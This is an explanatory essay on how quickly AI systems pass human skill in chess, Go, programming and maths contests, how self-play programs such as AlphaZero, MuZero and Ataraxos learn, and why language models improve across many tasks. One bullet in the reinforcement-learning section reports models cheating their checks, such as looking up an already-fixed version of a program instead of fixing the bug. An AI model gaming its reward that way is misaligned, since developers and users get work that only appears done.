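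Whether machines pass the best human soon after reaching human level depends on which humans define that level. Chess programs took about three decades to get from beating an average player to beating the best one, and half that time to get there from beating professionals. Someone who first noticed them at the professional stage might have thought that the human range was narrow.

Go looks similar. Scott Alexander's blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) recalls that he once used Go as an example of fast progress. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But those six months came after almost twenty years of slower progress. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old.

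*Jeopardy!* is another example. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* estimates that Watson took two or three years to get from the level of weaker champions to beyond the best one, but would have taken at least a decade to get there from beginner level.

The length of the crossing also depends on which event counts as its end. It took 40 years instead of 49 if it ended with Deep Blue's win in 1997 rather than when the ratings crossed nine years later. The ratings are better evidence that programs were reliably stronger, because they summarise many games and Deep Blue's match had only six.

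These figures are imprecise. The 800 rating comes from a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, which would lower the average rate to 34 points a year. Ratings for programs and people also come from largely separate pools of players. If the Swedish list rated programs 100 points too high, the crossing would have come a little over two years later. These errors could change the total of about five decades by only several years.

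### Why the climb took so long

If human brains are so similar, machines may have needed decades to get from the level of the weakest chess players to that of the strongest partly because people differ so much in practice. A reader who commented on Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, pointed out that a chess rating mixes general intelligence with training. Einstein would have played badly on his first day. The gap between ratings of 800 and 2900 is therefore largely between people who have hardly played and people who have played all their lives, while Yudkowsky's claim was about differences between brains. The same reader suggested that competitive games may have become popular because people can get so much better at them.

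This is a good objection to using the chess figures against Yudkowsky, but it matters less for predicting when machines will outperform people at work. Employers care how well a trained accountant does the accounts, regardless of how much of that skill comes from talent and how much from training.

Practice explains only part of the differences in people's performance. AI Impacts also collected cases in which people with similar training differed greatly. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while one scored 100. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. AI Impacts notes that such gaps could have many causes besides general ability.

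Alexander's essay considers several other explanations, including that the brain did not evolve to play chess. He imagines a child whose powerful gaming computer can run only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. When she needs a calculator, she builds one inside the game, and it performs only a few operations per second. Most people may play chess in a similarly indirect way, while the best players have found a way to use much more of the brain's power. If so, the weakest players are close to the worst possible play, and the human range covers most of the scale. Alexander offers driving as a counterexample. It uses the eyesight and coordination that brains evolved for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst and best human drivers.

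Alexander also considers whether machines look "human-level" only on average. A self-driving car may judge distances far better than a person and cope far worse with ice or animals on the road. He thinks this happens, but finds it odd that such extremes should so often average out to within the human range. One of his readers replied that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both sides have a chance, and so not in tasks like filling in spreadsheets. The list of crossing times may also leave out quick cases, which would make crossings look slower than they are across all tasks. Grace names arithmetic as a task at which machines went from below people to above them in years, not decades, but AI Impacts had not investigated it enough to include it among its examples.

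Alexander found the evidence most consistent with an enormous human range. Humans may be so far beyond other animals that the gap between an average person and Einstein is as large as the gap between a mouse and an average person. He offers brain volume as a rough check. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and he says this difference of 450 is about the same as that between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. But he gives a range of 275 to 500 for chimpanzees, which makes the second difference 550 to 775, so the comparison is weaker than he suggests. Brain volume is also only loosely related to intelligence.

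If Alexander is right, steady progress would take a long time to cross such a wide range. But evolution crossed it quickly, which would mean that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists.

Grace made rough estimates for a similar possibility. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of computing hardware, so it would have taken 35 to 70 doublings of hardware alone to gain the 2,102 points. She then estimated what a doubling of brain size might do for a person. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale ($\ln 2 / 0.1 \approx 7$). The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so seven standard deviations of size correspond to roughly two of intelligence. She estimates that this is worth about 300 Elo points in chess, so seven doublings of brain size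 would be enough to gain the 2,102 points.

If a general AI improved with more hardware the way brains seem to improve with size, it could therefore cross the human range much faster than chess programs did. But Grace calls each of the correlations problematic, and the estimate extrapolates from a weak correlation among ordinary people to a brain twice the normal size, larger than any person has.

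### Recent programming and mathematics contests

AI has gone from average to above the best human much faster in recent contests than it did in chess, taking two years at the International Olympiad in Informatics. In 2024, OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile of contestants and narrowly missed a bronze medal. A year later its successor placed in the 98th percentile, as The Decoder reports. In 2026 the specialised system described earlier, from a different developer, outscored every contestant.

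If the contestants' abilities follow a bell curve, going from the 49th percentile to the 98th in one year is a rise of about two standard deviations. Grace puts one standard deviation in chess at about 300 Elo points, so chess programs, improving at 43 points a year, needed about 14 years to rise by two. The comparison is loose, because olympiad contestants are the best students from each country and differ less in ability than chess players in general, so a standard deviation among them is a smaller step in skill. But it would have to be far smaller to explain the difference between one year and fourteen.

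The AtCoder World Tour Finals show a similar pace among professionals. The contest has a heuristic division, in which programmers write the best solution they can to an open-ended problem, and an algorithm division, which requires exact answers. In 2025 an OpenAI model led the heuristic final for most of its ten hours and finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division.

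In July 2026 OpenAI's system won both the heuristic and algorithm divisions. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem that they thought would favour people. Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. In the algorithm division, the system was still stuck on two of the five problems after two hours, and it solved the second of them only late in the contest. Borys Minaiev, who works on such models at OpenAI, said that the company's systems could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

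At the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems also took two years to go from a silver-medal score to reported full marks, but the full marks were checked less rigorously than the earlier scores. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, and two prominent mathematicians marked its answers. People had first translated the problems into a formal language for it, and it spent up to three days on some of them. In 2025 Google and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores. The olympiad's own markers confirmed Google's score, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers. The claims of full marks in 2026 rest on an investor's informal marking and on announcements by Huawei and Xiaohongshu.

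These contests all start from a high tier, since even the median olympiad contestant is far better than an average person or an ordinary programmer, so they do not show that the human range has become narrow. The chess table suggests that the last part of a climb is much shorter than the whole. The fair comparison is therefore with the nine or sixteen years that chess programs needed for their last few hundred points, and one or two years is still much faster.

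Any list of recent crossing times is also biased toward fast crossings, because a crossing can be timed only once it is complete. Suppose machines reached ordinary human level at ten tasks in 2022 and passed the best people at two of them by 2026. A list made in 2026 would include two crossings of four years or less and omit the other eight, including any that will take thirty years. The old board games have less of this problem because slow crossings have had time to finish. The recent results are good evidence that fast crossings now happen, but weak evidence of how common they are.

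### How far the gap grows afterwards

Progress might in principle stop near the level of the best people. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that machines and people might both reach a limit because the difficulty of problems can grow exponentially. Computers might then be about as smart as people, with faster access to knowledge.

Chess programs kept improving beyond the human level. The best rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year, slightly faster than the average for the climb through the human range. The highest rating any person had reached by then was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Taken literally, the 676-point gap would give Carlsen an expected score of about 0.02 per game, equivalent to one draw and 24 losses in 25 games. The gap is certainly large, but its exact size is uncertain because the two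 pools of players are largely separate.

In other tasks there is less room above the best people. In 2007, researchers proved that perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw, so no program can do better than that against a perfect opponent, though one could still get better at beating imperfect ones. The room above people may also depend on how well a task suits the brain. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Am I Stronger Yet?) argues that computers beat people by less at chess than at multiplication because chess involves strategic patterns that brains handle fairly well.

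A 2026 match measured the gap in Go more directly. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, with a head start of two stones. Before the match, some analysts had suggested a person might need six. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, according to The Korea Times (2026).

The handicap gave Shin an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, and he won by 11.5 points. KataGo made up seven points over 221 moves, though a player who is comfortably ahead may give up points to stay safe. Shin had studied the program for months, but he said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with a two-stone handicap. He also thought that KataGo was "too perfect" and did not take desperate risks when it was behind. He might need a larger handicap for an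 even match against a program that took more risks when losing.

The best humans have also improved, partly because of the machines. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, said that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with three stones. AI Impacts makes the same point about chess, where Carlsen has called the program AlphaZero his "hero" and his record rating may be partly due to what players have learned from such programs.

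## Why does a method that wins at one game often win at others?

Five of the eight wins up to 2019 came from methods that had already worked at another task. DeepMind's programs from AlphaGo onwards show why most clearly. In successive versions, the researchers removed the need for human games, then for features specific to Go, and finally for the rules. The programs stayed as strong or became stronger, and the method spread from one game to sixty.

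AlphaGo first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero, its successor from October 2017, started from random moves and learned only through self-play. It easily beat the version that had defeated Ke Jie, so human examples were not necessary for superhuman Go.

AlphaGo Zero still used some facts that hold for Go but not for most other games. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change who is winning, so the program turned every position into eight training examples. It also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped both. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its use in Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board.

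### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position $s$ and outputs two things. One is $\mathbf{p}$, a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The other is $v$, an estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Before training, the network's parameters $\theta$ are random, so both outputs are worthless. They improve through a loop:

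1. The program searches. From the current position it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play. At every step it favours moves that have a high probability in $\mathbf{p}$, have led to good positions so far, or have had few tries. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program adds this estimate to the average for each move on the way there.
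2. It chooses a move. The share of simulations that began with each move gives a new list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program picks a move at random according to that list.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the outcome $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. It adjusts the network so that, for positions from these games, $\mathbf{p}$ moves towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ moves towards $z$. The next games use the adjusted network.

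The adjustment in step 4 makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z - v)^2$ penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network estimated 0.4, the penalty is $(1 - 0.4)^2 = 0.36$ if the player won and $(-1 - 0.4)^2 = 1.96$ if the player lost.

The term $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}$ penalises differences between the network's initial move probabilities and the result of the search. Suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search then spends 20%, 20% and 60% of its simulations on them, because the third move turns out to be best. The penalty is $-(0.2 \ln 0.5 + 0.2 \ln 0.3 + 0.6 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.35$. If the network had given 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the penalty would have been 0.95, the lowest possible value for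 this search result.

The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant $c$. It keeps the parameters from growing large, which makes the network less likely to fit chance details of particular games.

The loop works because the search looks ahead, so it usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training then teaches the network to guess immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. The outcome $z$ keeps the program from merely reinforcing its own predictions, because the rules of the game determine who won regardless of what the network predicted.

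No step in the loop is specific to one game. To move from Go to chess, a researcher only has to supply the rules of chess and a way to describe its positions and moves.

### From Go to chess and shogi

Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games, except the amount of random noise that makes the program explore unusual moves. Chess was a serious test of the method because DeepMind had designed the network for Go, where a group of stones works much the same way anywhere on the board and mainly affects its neighbours. In chess, a pawn's options depend on its row, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

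Human chess experts had also spent decades improving conventional programs. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, evaluated positions with features that people had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety, and relied on many search techniques specific to chess. AlphaZero used none of these. It played 100 games against a leading program in each game, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
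|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish at chess, a lead of about 100 Elo points. It won while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves.

In the chess matches, AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while Stockfish ran on 64 ordinary processor threads. In Go, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for much less time than the strongest one. These results are therefore better evidence that the method reached superhuman strength in three games than of its exact margin over each opponent.

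AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. The training used a great deal of computation, since 5,000 chips generated games at once. In the full nine hours of chess training, the program played 44 million games against itself, more than 1,300 per second.

AlphaZero's method worked across games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each one, starting from random parameters. What one copy had learned about chess therefore did not help another learn shogi, even though the two games are related. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) states that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well. The chess network's inputs and outputs do not even fit Go, because it takes in an 8-by-8 board and chooses among 4,672 possible moves, while Go has a 19-by-19 board and 362 possible moves.

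*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the full results, nevertheless called the program "a single system" that had mastered all three games. That is accurate if "system" means the learning procedure. AlphaZero is strong evidence for the method reading but no evidence for the system reading.

### Removing the rules

AlphaZero was given the rules, and its search used them to determine what position would follow each move, which moves were legal, and when a game was over. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, instead learned to predict all three from experience.

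MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or a video game screen, into an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible action and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third predicts good actions and the eventual result, as AlphaZero's network does. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained the network only to make these predictions accurate and did not require the internal state to resemble a board (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019).

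MuZero still received a list of legal moves for the position actually on the board, and it played its practice games in an ordinary simulator that enforced the rules. It worked without the rules only when searching ahead. Even so, it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

Because the search no longer needed the rules, the method could also be used on games where the program had no usable description of what each action does. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, again with a separate run for each. Its median score across the games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%.

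The Atari games are especially useful evidence because other researchers had chosen the set and the results cover every game in it, including the failures. MuZero outscored the human tester on 51 of the 57 games, or 89%. That is a rough success rate for one method on one kind of task, though the testers were not the best players in the world.

MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points, while the tester scored 4,753. It also scored zero or close to it in *Pitfall!* and *Venture*, earned only about a fifth of the tester's score in *Private Eye*, and did worse than random play in *Skiing* and *Solaris*. A method that learns from rewards has little to learn from if random actions almost never earn them.

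### Games with hidden information

In chess and Go both players see the whole board, but in poker and Stratego each player knows things the other does not, which causes trouble for AlphaZero's kind of search. A good chess move is good regardless of what the player would have done in some other position, whereas a bluff in poker works only if the player would also have bet with a strong hand. Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that MuZero did not directly address games with hidden information.

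Stratego is an extreme case of a game with hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, learns the rank of an opposing piece only when two pieces fight, and wins by capturing the enemy flag. Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, whereas two-player Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, few enough for a program to reason about all of them.

DeepMind's DeepNash earned its top-three Stratego ranking in 2022 on a website that most strong players had already left. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 in demonstrations at the 2023 world championship, and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Their own program, Ataraxos, is the first to achieve a superhuman result at Stratego. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

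Ataraxos trains its networks for arranging and moving the pieces through self-play, starting from random parameters. It then trains a "belief" network to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces, using self-play games in which their true identities are available. During a match, a search draws many plausible arrangements from the belief network, plays out possible moves against each, and shifts the program's choice towards the moves that worked best. In its main match, Ataraxos looked up to 40 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and took about 1.3 seconds per move.

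Self-play is less stable when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that usually plays rock will learn to beat itself with paper, then scissors, then rock again, without getting any better. Sokota and colleagues counteracted this by pulling the program back towards random play and limiting how much each round of training could change it. They used a strong pull and allowed large changes early in training, then reduced both together.

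Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost one and drew four. The games took place over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he had time to look for a weakness he could exploit repeatedly, as people have found in strong Go programs. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

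Renting the chips for Ataraxos's final training run would have cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Their Ataraxos figure excludes researchers' time and earlier experiments, but the gap is still very large. Ataraxos was cheaper to train partly because its simulator was faster and partly because it needed only about a thirtieth as many practice games as DeepNash.

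Sokota and colleagues applied the same techniques to three other games:

- In Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, the program won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. Its closest result, 26 wins to 21 against Niemeijer, came before the researchers had added search. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14.
- In Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate and see everyone's cards but their own, it outscored the best earlier programs and got a perfect score in 58% to 90% of games, depending on the number of players.
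- In dou dizhu, a popular Chinese card game that pits one player against two, it beat the best earlier programs.

The programs played people only in the two versions of Stratego, so the other results do not show that they were superhuman. The "same techniques" also vary more than AlphaZero's did. Ataraxos uses a different kind of search and needed a separate network to arrange the pieces. The programs all learn by playing themselves and then use search to improve on what they have learned.

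### Real-time strategy games

In StarCraft II and Dota 2, players act continuously, see only part of the map, and make thousands of decisions per game. DeepMind and OpenAI applied self-play to these games in 2019, but they added human help that AlphaZero had not used, and neither system reached fully superhuman play.

AlphaStar started by imitating human games of StarCraft II. It then trained against a league of other programs, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Even so, the top 0.2% of players remained ahead of it. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, but only with a restricted choice of characters. In training, it earned points for useful intermediate steps that people had selected, and it played some of its practice games against its own earlier versions.

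Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a program could manage without these aids in a simpler strategy game. In Generals.io, two players expand their territory on a grid, see only the squares near their own, and try to capture each other's base. The agent started from random parameters and learned by playing against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It did not use search during games. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

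The agent came first in all ten weekly tables of the game's public ranking during a two-month trial and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever. It won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu, the other highest-rated player. If the agent and shimatetsu had been equally strong, the agent would have had about a 3% chance of doing at least that well.

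Speed probably explains less of this than it did for AlphaStar, because both players in Generals.io can make only one move every half-second. A person may still find it hard to choose good moves at that pace. The game also has only several thousand active players and no professional circuit like those in chess and Go, so its best player is probably further from the limit of human ability.

Straka and colleagues still had to give their agent some help. An untrained agent almost never captures a distant base by accident, so it would rarely receive a reward. They started training with the two bases 2 to 6 squares apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved, since the full game requires a distance of at least 17. Their result shows that leagues and human examples are not always necessary in strategy games, but it is unclear whether the simpler method would be enough for StarCraft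 II, which is far more complicated.

### What the method needs

All of these games share properties that most work lacks:

- A fast and accurate simulator exists. The simulator for Generals.io can process 42.8 million turns per second on one graphics processor. At the game's normal speed, that is about eight months of play every second.
- The result is clear and automatic. Nobody has to judge whether AlphaZero won a game of chess. The program also has to win sometimes while it is still bad, or there is nothing to reinforce.
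- Repetition is cheap and failure does no harm. If AlphaZero's 44 million practice games of chess had taken an hour each, one after another, they would have lasted about 5,000 years.

MuZero weakens the first requirement, because it learns for itself what its actions lead to, but it does not remove the third. Its main version used 20 billion video frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. Another version used a hundredth as many, 200 million frames or about 39 days of play, and still reached a median of 731% of the tester's score. Even 39 days of trial and error would be unacceptable on a hospital ward.

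Some real tasks, such as driving, can be simulated, but a program trained in a simulator learns to succeed under the simulator's rules, even where they differ from reality. Board games do not have this problem, because the rules in the computer are exactly the rules of the game. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their claim to decision problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

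### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, offered a general explanation for such successes in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that the methods that win in the long run are general ones that can make use of more and more computation, above all search and learning. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The cost of computation falls enormously over decades.
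2. During a single project the available computation hardly changes, so researchers look for progress by building their own knowledge of the task into the program.
3. This helps at first, but built-in knowledge does not improve when computers get cheaper, and it can make a program harder to extend.
4. Search and learning do improve with more computation, so they eventually overtake programs that depend on human knowledge.

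The lesson is bitter because later programs leave out the knowledge that researchers worked hardest to include. AlphaZero fits this account well, since it beat Stockfish without any of the expertise that people had put into Stockfish over the years.

Straka and colleagues observed something similar on a small scale. They compared agents that received only the final result with agents that also received points for progress, calculated with a formula based on human knowledge of the game. The agents with progress points led by 150 Elo after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48 hours. The researchers expect the lead to keep shrinking, but they did not run the comparison long enough to see whether it would disappear.

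Ataraxos fits Sutton's claim less well. Its techniques are general, as he would predict, but it beat the best human player with a small fraction of the computation used by DeepNash, which had not done so. A better learning method mattered more in this case than more computation. Sutton's claim is about trends over decades, so one comparison does not refute it, but it does show that the program that used more computation can be the weaker one.

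A more basic objection is that games make Sutton's claim look stronger than it is. With a perfect simulator, more computers produce more practice games, so computation turns directly into experience. In most work it does not, because twice as many computers will not give a program twice as many patients to treat or negotiations to learn from. Researchers also tend to choose games because they have simulators and clear results, so victories in games are weak evidence about tasks that have neither.

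Sutton also cited two fields outside games, speech recognition and computer vision, where learning from large collections of recordings and photographs overtook methods based on human ideas about sounds and shapes. Neither field had a simulator comparable to a chess program's, but both had a great deal of existing data, much of it labelled by people with the correct answer. More computation can therefore help without a simulator if there is another large source of experience. Where a task has neither, the success of self-play in games gives little reason to expect the same method to work.

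## Why do language models get better at many tasks at the same time?

Language models learn much of what they can do from text that people have written, so they depend less on simulators than game-playing programs do. Two stages of their training can each raise scores on many tasks at once. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then improves it at mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

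### What predicting text teaches

During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss is $-\ln p$. The loss is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

The text used to train a language model contains examples of many tasks, so developers don't have to specify each one. A bilingual website contains translations, a textbook contains worked problems, and a programming forum contains broken code followed by a fix. To predict the translation, the solution or the fix well, the model has to get better at translating, calculating and debugging. Greg Burnham, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), recalls that when language models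 were taking off, training them to predict fairly unfiltered web text beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

A model can learn a skill, such as chess, from text alone. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from the website Lichess, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models never saw a board and nobody gave them the rules. They learned to play about as well as an average player because predicting the next move well requires some understanding of the game.

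Pretraining can teach a skill only if the skill leaves traces in text. Billions of chess moves are recorded online, but very few people write down exactly how hard they turned a stiff key. Pretraining also teaches a model to predict what people write, whether or not they are correct, so it is not obvious how it could do better than the people it learned from.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

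One way is to average out individual errors. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. With eleven such judges, the figure is about 92%.

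A language model can work something like this vote, because its probabilities reflect how often people gave each answer. How closely it follows the majority depends on a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. Before choosing a token, the program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives three chess moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1 these stay the same, and at 0.5 they become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most popular move.

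Zhang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that perfectly imitates a group of people cannot outscore the best of them when sampled at temperature 1, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, the model gives the most popular answers more often, so it can outscore the best person if those answers are good enough.

Three chess models were trained on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.95, so the model capped at 1000 had become far stronger than anyone in its training data. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass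 the best players in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its training games were less varied. Weak players blunder in different ways, so their blunders cancel out, while stronger players' mistakes are more alike. In common positions, the players in the 1500 data did choose more similar moves. Most middlegame positions occur only once in the data, so the researchers could not measure this there, and the explanation is plausible but not proven.

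A model can also benefit when the people it learns from know different things. Suppose ten specialists answer multiple-choice questions with four options. Each knows the answers in one field and guesses in the other nine, so each scores 32.5% on average on a test that covers the ten fields equally. On any question, one specialist knows the right answer and a quarter of the other nine guess it on average, so it gets 32.5% of the responses, while each wrong answer gets 22.5%. A model that has learned these percentages and always picks the most popular answer will score 100%. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this kind of gain "skill selection" and the averaging of errors "skill denoising". They add a third route, "skill generalization", and find that diverse training data helps a model surpass its sources.

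Voting doesn't help when people make the same mistakes. If the three judges all copied their answers from the same unreliable book, their majority would be no better than one judge. Voting makes things worse when people are usually wrong. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, and they made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right just 35% of the time. A vote also can't produce an answer that nobody gives. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Their best models were about as good as an average player, so averaging is a poor explanation for victories over the best people in the world.

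### Rewards instead of examples

Reinforcement learning can go further because it does not need anyone to show the model a good solution. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used a common version of it. Their models made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The method then compares each reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar{r}$ for that problem and divides by the standard deviation $s$:

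$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, $\bar{r} = 0.25$ and $s \approx 0.43$. The successful attempts get $A_i \approx 1.73$, which makes their steps more likely, and the failures get about −0.58, which makes theirs less likely. These values don't depend on whether a person would have solved the problem the same way.

How an answer is checked depends on the subject. For mathematics, Cheng and colleagues had a program compare the final answer with the known one, and for programming they ran the code on test cases. A correct science answer can be worded in many ways, so they used a small language model to judge those. Checks are also useful after training, because a program can search through many attempts and keep one that passes.

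This approach fails in three situations:

- *No attempt succeeds.* If all 16 rewards are 0, the model learns nothing, like MuZero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has only a 28% chance of getting at least one success in 16 attempts, though the chance rises to 92% with 128. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as especially severe in subjects the model has not met before.
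- *There is no good check.* *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) points out that fixed rules work poorly where valid answers take many forms. A legal opinion or a business plan has no answer key.
- *The check rewards the wrong thing.* Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that models find ways to cheat. A model asked to fix a bug might, for example, look up the later version of the program in which someone had already fixed it.

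Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or mostly makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. They can test this by giving the original model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. On problems from AIME, the American mathematics exam, the smaller of Cheng and colleagues' two models lost its advantage over the original at 64 attempts, which suggests training had mainly made existing abilities more reliable. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, the trained models kept an advantage. Such puzzles were probably rare in pretraining, so the models seem to have learned something new.

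### One ability or many?

Pretraining and reinforcement learning can both raise many scores at once. The model could be gaining one ability, which Burnham calls the "deep" world, or dozens, which he calls the "contingent" world.

In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by increasing this ability, which makes it better at everything. In the contingent world, a model has many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities.

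Test scores alone can't easily distinguish the two worlds, since newer models would do better on most benchmarks in either one. Burnham sees a little evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models up to 2025. Anthropic had focused on programming agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and its models were excellent at this work but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If there were only one ability, they should have been exceptional at mathematics too.

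A better test is to train a model on one subject and measure its scores on the others. Those scores should also rise if the subjects depend on shared abilities, but not if they have improved together only because of how models happen to be trained.

### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that did well at mathematics. Most had not improved much at other tasks. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had only been pretrained.

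They trained it on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned by imitation, from correct solutions that a larger model had written. The other learned by reinforcement learning and received only a reward for correct final answers. Each average in the table covers four tests:

| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
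| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other language tasks (conversation, instructions, common sense) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The 51.0 is the average of the four scores that the paper lists, although the paper itself prints 60.0.

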